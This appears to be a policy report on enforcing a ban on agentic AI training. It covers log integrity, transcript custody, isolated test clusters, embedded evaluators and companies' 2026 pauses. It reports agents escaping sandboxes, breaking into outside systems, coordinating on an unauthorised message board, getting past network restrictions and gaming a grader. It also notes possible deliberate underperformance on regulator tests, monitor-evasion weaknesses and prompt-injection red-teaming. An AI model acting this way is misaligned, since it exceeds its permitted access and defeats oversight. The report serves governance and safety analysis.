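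Requiring this evidence would make another field in the log less useful. The verifier needs the exact tokens to rerun an episode accurately, and a trainer needs them too. If all honest testers had to store them, stored tokens would no longer be a sign of training.

### What an unaltered log proves

A log is more useful if nobody can rewrite it later. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. Changing an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one in the next entry, so hiding the change would require rewriting every later entry. If the operator regularly sends the latest hash to the inspector, neither the operator nor the developer can delete or reorder earlier entries without being caught.

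The log's location also matters, because agents might tamper with it. Zarov and colleagues' agents have administrator rights in their sandboxes and could rewrite almost any file there, so the researchers trust nothing inside them. KCoder writes its record of a session to a file in the sandbox, but Li and colleagues use that file only for troubleshooting and train on the records that the intermediary keeps.

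None of this prevents someone from writing a false entry. Liu, who replayed the actions of small trained networks and kept the record in a hash chain, warns that a replay cannot show that the record-keeper was honest. The same is true of the chain. Both checks test what he calls trace integrity, and he argues that passing them does not establish any of five other properties that people also call auditability. A developer that ran its own environment could log a 100-task test accurately, leave out 2,304 training episodes and hand over an intact chain.

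Liu's experiments also suggest that, without a checkpoint fingerprint, an inspector could not easily tell whether two transcripts came from the same model by comparing behaviour. He summarised each network's recorded actions as a set of rules and found that the rules of independently trained networks overlapped considerably. In new situations, however, the networks chose the same action 51.4% of the time, no better than chance. Similar transcripts are therefore weak evidence that the same model produced them, although language models may differ from Liu's tiny networks.

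An independent operator has little reason to hide episodes, and it observes the tasks and times itself. The developer can still lie about anything that happens on its own machines, such as which weights were running, so an inspector would have to test those entries with output fingerprints. To find missing episodes, an inspector could compare the log with the chip time the developer has accounted for, since every episode needs inference. Staff might also reveal that a developer was bypassing the log. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, though they say the effect depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. A few engineers could probably run a small hidden environment, so whistleblowing is a weak safeguard against the smallest violations.

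Even a complete and truthful log stops when the episode ends. It can record which systems received the transcript and score from the environment, but the developer's server already has the task and every tool result, because the model needed them to choose its next action. In Zarov and colleagues' system, that server uses ordinary messages to reconstruct the exact tokens of the whole episode, with their probabilities, and needs only the reward to turn the episode into training data.

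## Restricting who runs the environment and who keeps the transcripts

A usage log can record that a developer received a transcript, but custody rules could prevent the developer from receiving it. To train a model with reinforcement learning, a developer needs the model's weights, a record of its attempts and a score for each attempt. The developer already has the weights, but if someone else holds the environment and the transcripts, the developer lacks the data to compute a weight update.

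Custody rules would also deal with small LoRA runs and later training on old test results, both of which inspectors watching the chips could miss. Inspectors would not have to work out what a batch of episodes was for. Developers have a reason to accept such rules, because they learn more from a test their models have never seen. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, makes this point in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

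Custody is hard to restrict because a developer's server normally receives the task and every tool result while its model works. A custody rule has to deal with that traffic, and there are three main ways to do it.

### An outside evaluator runs the environment

An evaluator could run the test itself and call the model through an interface:

1. The evaluator keeps the tasks, tools and hidden checks in its own sandbox.
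2. The developer declares a checkpoint and lets the evaluator send requests to it.
3. The evaluator's harness sends the leap-year complaint. The developer's server runs the model and returns a command.
4. The harness runs the command in the evaluator's sandbox and sends back the output, and so on until the model stops.
5. The developer's server deletes the requests and replies.
6. The evaluator grades the result, keeps the transcript and tells the developer the success rate.

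The arrangement depends on the deletion in step 5. The developer never receives the hidden checks or the score for each attempt, but it could score the attempts itself by asking another model to judge them or by writing its own checks for a bug that it can now read about.

ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, tests commercial models on similar terms. It sends its "semi-private" tasks to the companies' interfaces, requires every company to sign a zero-data-retention agreement promising not to store the tasks, and works with the companies to prevent accidental storage. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) still warns that the 120 semi-private tasks in the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark carry some risk of leakage because commercial interfaces have handled them. ARC Prize keeps another 120 tasks fully private for final scoring.

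An inspector could examine the developer's server and its deletion settings, but a program that copies requests before deleting them would be easy to hide. The evaluator's own copy of the transcripts is more useful, because the inspector can search for it in fingerprinted training records like Liu and Sharma's. The evaluator could also put a canary string, a code that appears nowhere else, in every task and check whether later models can complete the string. This would catch accidental training on the tasks, but a developer determined to cheat would remove the strings first.

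The evaluator must also know which model is answering. Output fingerprints would help, but outside testers do not always get to test the final product. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a general way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration.

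The developer has to trust the evaluator too. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries during cybersecurity tests at two outside partners.

### The developer tests on machines cut off from training

Many developers will not want to depend on an outsider for every test. They could run the environment themselves on isolated machines:

1. The developer sets aside a cluster with no connection to its training systems, and an inspector checks the network and storage.
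2. A custodian appointed by the regulator installs the environment.
3. The developer copies in a checkpoint. Weights may enter the cluster but never leave it.
4. The model attempts the tasks, and the transcripts stay on the cluster's disks.
5. Staff who need to read a transcript do so at a screen inside the facility.
6. Scores leave through a gate, a program that limits the size and format of each message and keeps a copy for the inspector.
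7. The custodian eventually wipes the disks.

The gate is fairly easy to police because scores are much smaller than transcripts. A 32,000-token transcript takes up 128 kilobytes at four bytes per token. If the gate let out 10 kilobytes a day, which is plenty for a page of scores, smuggling out one such transcript would take almost 13 days. Smuggling out thirty, the smallest batch that *CoTrace* used for fine-tuning, would take more than a year, or about three months if the developer compressed them to a quarter of their size.

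The developer would gain little from training inside the cluster, since the new weights could not leave it, and any weight update that a detector found there would prove a violation.

The inspector still has to trust that the cluster is isolated and that nobody carries data out on a disk. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports Anthropic's disclosure that Claude models had reached the open internet from cybersecurity test environments that should have been sealed off, and had then entered outside organisations' systems. A company could also leave such a gap on purpose, so inspectors should test the isolation themselves, without warning, by trying to send data out from inside.

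### Only the score comes back

The strictest arrangement hides the tasks from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. It could use a trusted execution environment, the protected area of a chip that Scher and Thiergart proposed for confirming which model an inspector is testing:

1. The evaluator encrypts its tasks and grader, and the developer encrypts its checkpoint.
2. Both send their files to a protected machine, which runs only a program that both have approved.
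3. The model, harness and sandbox all run inside, so no request reaches the developer's servers.
4. The program grades the episodes, releases a signed score and erases the rest.

Evaluators have already kept tasks secret from developers in simpler tests. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) mentions a confidential biosecurity benchmark in which the secure computation took just over a minute. It also cites Google DeepMind staff, who write that in another privately run evaluation "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." They expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity and government tests. An agentic test would probably take much longer than a minute, because every command has to run inside the protected space.

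An inspector could read the approved program and check the chip's signed statement of what it ran. Everyone would have to trust both the chip and the grader. Scher and Thiergart have doubts about existing chips, but the grader may be the bigger problem.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) illustrates why. OpenAI took 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One test required a function name that the description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed. OpenAI could find these faults because it had the problems, the tests and its model's attempts. A developer who receives only a score cannot tell whether the model is weak or the grader is faulty. Under a tool-only regime, the developer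 would also have little reason to investigate, since a grader that rejects correct work makes an agent look like a tool. The regulator would have to audit the grader.

A score also gives the developer some information to train on. It could make random changes to the weights, submit each version and keep whichever scored best, which amounts to a slow form of training without gradients. Chance makes this expensive when each change is small. At a success rate near 40%, the number of independent attempts needed at each checkpoint to detect a one-point improvement, if the difference must be twice its standard error, is

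n = 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.005² = 19,200

Larger improvements would show up much sooner. An evaluator could limit the number of submissions, or reveal only whether a model had crossed the threshold for a stricter tier. ARC Prize did something similar in its 2025 contest. Entrants saw their scores on the semi-private tasks during the contest, but the organisers scored entries on the private tasks only once, after it closed.

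### Two benchmarks that developers could see

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, shows how a benchmark's funding can determine who holds it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 questions, and can see the questions and solutions except for a holdout set of 50. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems believed only Epoch would use them. Their non-disclosure agreements required them to keep the problems confidential but did not restrict how OpenAI could use the problems.

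In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Besiroglu said that Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. Another participant told Epoch to get it in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. OpenAI has denied using the problems to guide the development of o1 or o3. A commenter in *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* worries that, even without training on the problems directly, a developer could use them to check a reward model and then use that reward model in training.

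The holdout set allows a partial check, because a model that had trained on the other 250 questions should do better on them than on the 50 it had never seen. The comparison is not very sensitive. If a model solves a quarter of the questions, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 6.7 percentage points

A gap of less than about 13 points could therefore be due to chance, even if the two sets are equally difficult. More importantly, a holdout set detects a model that has learned particular questions. Agentic training that made a model generally better at fixing software would raise its scores on both seen and unseen tasks, so a regulator might find no gap.

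SWE-bench Verified's problems come from public code repositories, so nobody controlled access to them. In February 2026, OpenAI investigated whether models had already seen them. It had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about each problem for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and another judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given away the answer. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini produced the fix for one task, down to the line numbers, from little more than the task's ID.

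This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems. Because the code and discussions were already online, it is not good evidence that anyone had trained the models as agents in the benchmark's environment. OpenAI now recommends password-protecting published benchmarks, filtering training data with canary strings, and using privately written tasks. A regulator could question each new model in the same way to find leaks from the regulator's own tests. This method would be less likely to detect reinforcement learning, because a model may improve at a task without memorising its text.

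### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Under this approach the developer keeps the test transcripts, so the evaluators cannot prevent it from training on them, though they might be able to see whether it does.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, speak to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started work with employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access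 to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly challenge, but cannot veto METR's findings.

OpenAI's evaluators have less freedom. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had also promised "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors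 could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

Some of the agreed access would still help an inspector enforce a ban on agentic training. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms under which METR will sample checkpoints, training episodes and evaluation episodes from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Someone with both sets of episodes could look for test transcripts among the training data. However, METR's assignment is to look for misaligned behaviour in that one run, and a developer breaking the ban would be more likely to use a smaller one. Transluce will see many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs during its six-week pilot,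 but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Embedded evaluators also depend on what employees feel able to tell them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they were dismissed over their communications with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account.

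The terms that Reuters and Transluce describe cover what evaluators may see and publish, but they don't limit what the developer may do with transcripts of the evaluators' tests. A regime that relied on METR or the UK AI Security Institute as custodians would need to add such a limit.

Deep access can make it harder to keep tests secret from the developer. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure like that of an employee studying similar questions. But an evaluator who runs private tasks on the developer's hardware gives the developer access to those tasks. Transluce may use some of its own evaluations during the pilot, for which OpenAI supplies the devices and infrastructure. One solution is for embedded staff to examine training while a separate custodian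 runs the secret tests. The custodian would also need independent funding. Tom's Guide mentions an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and notes that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

### Frequent tests, repairs and rebuilt environments

Developers may object that they test too often to involve an outsider, but automation would remove much of the delay, and the number of episodes is manageable. For example, the five routine tests in one of Ivison and colleagues' training runs would come to about 1,335 episodes on Terminal-Bench 2.1. A developer that needed results within minutes could use an isolated cluster.

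Most developers of tools would also need few agentic tests. A company training a translation model can measure its translations as often as it likes without a sandbox, and needs only occasional agentic tests, to show that the model has not become an agent. Testing more often also makes the best score less reliable. With the standard error of 4.8 points that Li and colleagues reported, the highest-scoring of 20 equally good checkpoints would on average score about 9 points above its true level.

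Repairing faults is harder without transcripts. Patricia Paskov, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, describes a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). If a red team gets a coding tool to send out a user's passwords, the developer can see from a failure rate that something is wrong, but not which planted instruction caused it. The custodian could describe the fault in writing, or release a few transcripts and record who received them. Engineers could then often fix the problem without training, perhaps by removing a tool or blocking outgoing messages. The custodian would have to keep the number of released transcripts too small for a fine-tuning batch.

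Custody rules do little to constrain a developer that builds its own environment. SWE-bench tasks were made by taking a bug that programmers had already fixed in a public repository, restoring the code to its earlier state, and using tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. Anyone can do the same with other repositories, and the software for running the episodes is free. A developer could also reconstruct an official task from its description, much as a reader of this report could write the leap-year exercise.

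A regulator could forbid developers to run any agentic environment outside an approved custodian's control. Inspectors would then have to prove only that a developer had run one, not what it was for. But an ordinary software company already has code, a command line and automated tests, which make up most of an environment. The ban would therefore have to cover connecting a model to them, and inspectors would still have to find out when that happened.

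Custody would at least keep the regulator's own tasks out of training data. Also, if an inspector found 50,000 agentic transcripts on a developer's disks, the developer could no longer explain them as leftovers from required tests.

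## Applying one rule to every agentic run

A government that cannot tell testing from training could restrict every run in which a capable model uses tools, whatever the developer plans to do with the transcripts. Or it could ignore how the model was made and judge only what the finished model can do.

Hardly anyone has proposed enforcing a ban on agentic training by restricting every agentic run. Support for the idea is implicit in what AI companies did in 2026, after their agents broke out of both tests and training runs. Judging the finished model has named supporters, although they would also regulate training.

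### An escape from a test and an escape from training

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to reinforcement learning runs in May and June, on research models the company did not intend to release. In many of those environments OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents, but the agents found ways to get both. OpenAI later found that its agents had probed forbidden parts of their environments increasingly often during one of the runs, and that training had then reinforced such behaviour.

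The July tests included 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission.

OpenAI's monitoring at the time depended partly on the purpose of a run. The company monitored many of its biggest training runs, which it considered among its riskiest work, but not these tests. It estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Because the agents did their damage during a test that was not training them, the incident is good evidence that safety precautions should not depend on whether a run will change the weights.

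The next escape happened in training on 20 September, when an agent was doing a search task with a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. According to the news agency IANS's account of OpenAI's report, the search tool returned irrelevant results and the agent guessed that its task came from BrowseComp, a public benchmark of hard-to-find information. It searched a stored copy of the benchmark's questions for the answer, then got past the network restrictions and consulted a public chatbot. The agent's guess was reasonable, since the same task can be used for training or evaluation.

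Rediff reports that OpenAI called this incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, but it was the first since the company tightened its security. Staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model, even though the reward already penalised the behaviour.

### What the companies stopped

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. The pause depended on what a run could do, so it covered both test and training episodes. OpenAI restored a restricted way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately.

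The pause OpenAI announced on 18 August was narrower. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued so that it could check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. Work on customer-facing products also continued, Fortune (2026) reported.

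For two weeks, OpenAI treated some of its models roughly as a tool-only regime would require, doing no reinforcement learning on them but continuing to test them. The terms would not have covered the research model behind most of the July attack, because OpenAI never meant to deploy it. The company had quarantined that model's weights separately.

Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and had separately paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A rule about weight updates would not have applied to the halted evaluations, because they were tests.

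OpenAI's response to the September escape was the broadest of these actions. After stopping the affected run, it decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. "With tool-use" could limit all three activities or only inference, but either reading covers both agentic tests and agentic training.

| Action in 2026 | Training | Testing | Other work |
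|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July incident | Paused where advanced models could run code or reach the internet through tools | Paused on the same condition | The same condition applied throughout its research clusters |
| OpenAI, August | Two-week pause of reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment; largest planned run on hold | Smaller evaluations continued | Customer-facing work continued |
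| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments paused | Outside cybersecurity evaluations halted | Not part of the announcement |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Paused for the most capable models | Paused for the most capable models | Inference with tools paused for the same models |
| Anthropic, November to at least January | Pretraining of the next model delayed | No pause announced | Smaller internal research continued |

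Anthropic's delay in November had a different cause. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who says the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights before pretraining, and that no incident prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that pretraining will start in January at the earliest. The delay does not apply to agentic runs on existing models.

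### The end of the September pause

OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on its frontier models, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The statement does not mention evaluation separately, but evaluation is a form of internal inference, so it presumably resumed too.

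On 23 October, OpenAI said that it no longer gives frontier models live internet access during training and has them practise on stored web pages instead. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the company says it has set aside computing power for continuous red-teaming. OpenAI has also made large-scale red-teaming part of the safety cases (structured arguments that an activity is safe enough) it uses to decide whether training and evaluation can proceed.

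The internet restriction differs slightly between training and evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", so some evaluations may be exempt. The company will keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not said what those safeguards would be.

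During a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified this.

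OpenAI's written policies have also moved towards treating evaluation and training alike. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, called for safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The October terms extended safety cases from training to evaluation. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with no separate stage for testing.

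### Restricting every run

A government could turn these precautions into law. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its 2026 models, OpenAI has since August required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI thought might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity, the requirement covers all use with tools. US Rep. Lieu's office quotes the company as calling this "universal monitoring" of every agentic application of Astra.

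The rule helps regulators because an inspector who finds an unmonitored run does not have to work out what it was for, and a developer cannot excuse the run by calling it a test. The extra computing is substantial but bearable. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers, so a safety test of 30,000 episodes would use about as much computing as 36,000 unmonitored episodes.

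But universal monitoring would not enforce a ban on agentic training. A developer that isolates its sandboxes, monitors every action and stops runs promptly meets every condition, and can then use the transcripts to train its model to be a better agent. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on this basis. The companies were trying to keep agents from escaping, which can happen in any episode.

A government could ban agentic runs instead of attaching conditions to them. That would stop agentic training, but it would also stop the regulator's own tests. If the ban covered only "capable" models, someone would have to test each new model as an agent to find out whether the ban applied.

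OpenAI ran into a version of this problem during its broadest pause. The company would not resume until it had red-teamed its defences, so it assembled teams of agents, powered by its models with the strongest hacking skills, to look for ways out. Those agents used tools, and some escaped from virtual machines. OpenAI apparently had to exempt one kind of agentic run from the pause to learn whether the others were safe. A company can simply decide to make such an exception, but a government would need to know that the exempted runs were really tests and not training.

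Another compromise would be to allow every developer a small number of episodes for any purpose. Suppose the limit were 2,000 per model, just under the 2,304 in one of *CoTrace*'s training stages. If a model completed all 2,000 without overstepping its bounds, a regulator could be 95% confident only that its failure rate was below 3/2,000, or about one in 670. That is a weak guarantee for a widely used tool. The limit also wouldn't stop a developer from fine-tuning on a few dozen good transcripts, which 2,000 episodes would easily supply.

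One rule for every run would therefore work best alongside the ban. Regulators could require isolation and monitoring for all runs, because escape is a danger in all of them, and use other evidence to determine whether the transcripts reached a trainer. Monitoring might help with that too, since it would record every episode, though the developer would keep the records.

### Judging only the finished model

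The strongest recent support for judging finished models comes from the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI. In the November essay, Amodei proposed a US law under which government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models, and the regulator could ban the release of any that proved too dangerous, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans. A developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each new capability threshold, according to Yicai's Chinese business news report *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

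Both proposals include some duties that apply to training. Amodei would also require risk assessments before each new training run and before a company uses a model internally. The Future of Life Institute's tiers set duties for both training and deployment. A government that judged only the finished model would have to drop the earlier duties, and neither proposal calls for that.

If inspectors tested models for agentic capability instead of enforcing a ban on agentic training, they would not need access to training records, chips or network traffic. They could also catch a model that became a capable agent without any forbidden training, perhaps because it learned from examples of other agents' work or because somebody built a better harness. A ban on agentic training might miss such a model.

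A test's result depends heavily on its setup. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure while working on the same hacking tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model). A regulator who tested only the product might pass a model that becomes dangerous once somebody removes the harness and prompt.

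Regulators would therefore have to test models with some protections removed, which makes testing riskier. The UK AI Security Institute did this in a cybersecurity evaluation that began on 25 July. It gave the agents live internet access, to make their conditions closer to a human attacker's, and switched off the software that blocks dangerous cybersecurity requests. OpenAI says the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. A government that judged finished models would still have to regulate the conditions of agentic runs.

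Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Some of the agents in July read the published paper and code for their evaluation and reasoned about how its grader would judge them. Many kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the right answer because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do. These agents were trying to score higher, but a developer hoping for a lower tier could train its model to do badly on tasks that resembled the regulator's.

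A rule that applies only at release would also miss private models, such as the one behind most of the July attack. Extending the tests to internal use, as Amodei suggests for risk assessments, would help only if the developer admitted the model existed.

A developer could also continue training a model after it passes the test, and a short run may be enough to make it a better agent. A regulator could require a new test after every update to a commercial model. But if the developer had published the weights, anyone with enough chips could do the extra training, and nobody would have to submit the new model for testing unless the law also regulated training.

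## What counts as training: cases that fit neither side

The approaches described so far disagree about where training begins. Inspectors who monitor chips look for gradients, those who read training records look for agentic transcripts, and a government that judges only finished models needs no definition of training. The disagreement hardly matters for the leap-year bug, but it does matter when developers change weights to measure a model or improve an agent without changing its weights.

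### Fine-tuning a copy to find its limits

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so tests of the released version may understate what it could be trained to do. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, and used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software.

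The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. For biology, they trained it to alternate between reasoning and browsing the web. For cybersecurity, they gave it a terminal, security tools and a browser, and trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and used a separate benchmark, Cybench, to decide when to stop training.

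In biology, scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because the model had stopped refusing. On one set of questions, the released version had scored zero because it would not answer. In cybersecurity, the gain on professional challenges was within the margin of error, and every version scored zero on simulated networks unless it received hints. The fine-tuned copies did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached that level either. OpenAI did not release the copies.

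The cybersecurity half of this work was agentic training by any technical standard, but its purpose was to measure risk. Wallace and colleagues think the training helped little because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent, and most of its remaining failures were general ones, such as poor time management. A tool never trained as an agent would probably have more room to improve. A tool-only regime that allowed open-weight tools would therefore need this kind of test more than OpenAI did, since it is the most direct way to find out whether a user could turn the tool into an agent.

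Some fine-tuning for tests only removes a model's refusals. This is a form of elicitation, which means bringing out abilities the model already has. Training on 264 hacking challenges is an attempt to add new abilities. The distinction makes sense in principle, but both stages used the same software, and a developer can move from one to the other by changing the tasks.

A red team can also train a second model as an attacker. In the leap-year sandbox, the attacker might write the hostile line in the repository, and the grader would reward it whenever the coding tool sends out the user's passwords. Training updates the attacker's weights but not the tool's. If the attacker writes one line per attempt, its training is hardly agentic. But if it probes the tool over many turns and uses each result to plan its next move, the red team is training an agent that specialises in attacking software.

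### Learning from a few saved transcripts

Supervised fine-tuning on successful episodes is training, but the episodes may come from an ordinary test. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark DeepPlanning. An agent looks up flights, hotels and distances and then writes a travel plan, which a program scores between 0 and 1. They used 48 of the benchmark's 120 tasks for development and held out the other 72 for the final measurement.

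The smaller of their two main models, Qwen3.5-4B, attempted each development task eight times, for 384 episodes in total. The researchers kept the best transcripts for each task, up to three, if they scored at least 0.5, which left 82. The larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempted each task 12 times and produced 98 usable transcripts. They then trained a LoRA adapter for each model on its own transcripts. Separately, they improved the harness without changing any weights. The table gives the scores on the 72 held-out tasks.

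| Model | Original | Fine-tuned only | Improved harness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.164 | 0.290 | 0.297 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.323 | 0.454 | 0.442 | 0.449 |

Fine-tuning on 82 transcripts raised the smaller model's score by about three-quarters. These gains are well above 0.035, below which differences could be noise. They are for the better of two adapter designs at each model size, and the other design gained 0.095 and 0.048. A control adapter trained on transcripts with shuffled answers scored well below the original model, so the improvement came from what the transcripts contained.

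The 384 episodes amount to one modest benchmark with eight attempts per task, so a regulator's routine test could easily produce this much material.

Small sets of transcripts do not always help, though. *CoTrace* reports six more solved tasks from sets of 30 to 50, but Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful hacking episodes from a stronger internal model and saw no improvement. *SimuHome* (2025) reports fine-tuning two models on 204 successful GPT-5.1 transcripts from a simulated smart home where conditions change over time, and concludes that imitation alone could not teach the skills the benchmark requires. In these two cases the models imitated another model's successes, while the travel planners imitated their own. A few dozen transcripts may be enough to make a model do reliably what it already does sometimes, but not to teach it something new.

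Larger sets of transcripts can have a larger effect. *OffSeeker* (2026) fine-tuned a web research agent on 33,000 good transcripts kept from searches by proprietary models. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), from Microsoft's Mage team, used 318,837 transcripts from other models to train a model with four billion weights to operate a desktop computer. Before any reinforcement learning on its own attempts, the model scored 55.8% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks on which people score 72.4%. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 66.0%. A ban that mentioned only reinforcement learning, or only a model's own episodes, would have allowed most of that progress.

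### Getting better with the weights fixed

The improved harness in the table came from an automated search. In each round, Tian and colleagues ran the current harness four times on the 48 development tasks and gave the results to another language model, Kimi K3, which proposed two edits to the prompts, tools or rules. The researchers tested each edit with four more runs and kept the better one if it passed fixed criteria. For the smaller model, the search took 13 rounds and about 7,000 episodes, and the weights never changed.

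Search and fine-tuning produced nearly equal gains, but they fixed different problems. With the new harness, the smaller model delivered a plan on 90% of the held-out tasks, up from 55%, mainly because it no longer got stuck in loops or ran out of steps. Fine-tuning helped the larger model write better plans. A regulator who saw only the scores could not tell which method a developer had used.

Harness search has had mixed results in other settings. *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes a search on development tasks that raised a model's accuracy on held-out tasks from 26.8% to 28.6%. The same harness added 4.0 points for GPT-5.5, a model not used in the search. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a harness that reuses experience from earlier episodes solved 80.6% of Terminal-Bench tasks with GPT-5.3-Codex, 8.4 points more than OpenAI's own coding harness. In *BOXBOX* (2026), by contrast, agents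 with a harness optimised in advance improved performance 1.28-fold after four hours of work, while agents with an unoptimised harness improved it 1.44-fold. Letting the agent revise its own harness during the task raised the figure to 1.70-fold. Because the harness then changes in the middle of an episode, even a single test involves some improvement.

Choosing among checkpoints by score is a simpler way to improve with no further training. Much of the apparent gain is luck. Tian and colleagues prove a limit on it. If a developer picks the highest score among K candidates and each score has random error of size s, then on average the winner's score exceeds its true level by at most

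s · √(2 ln K)

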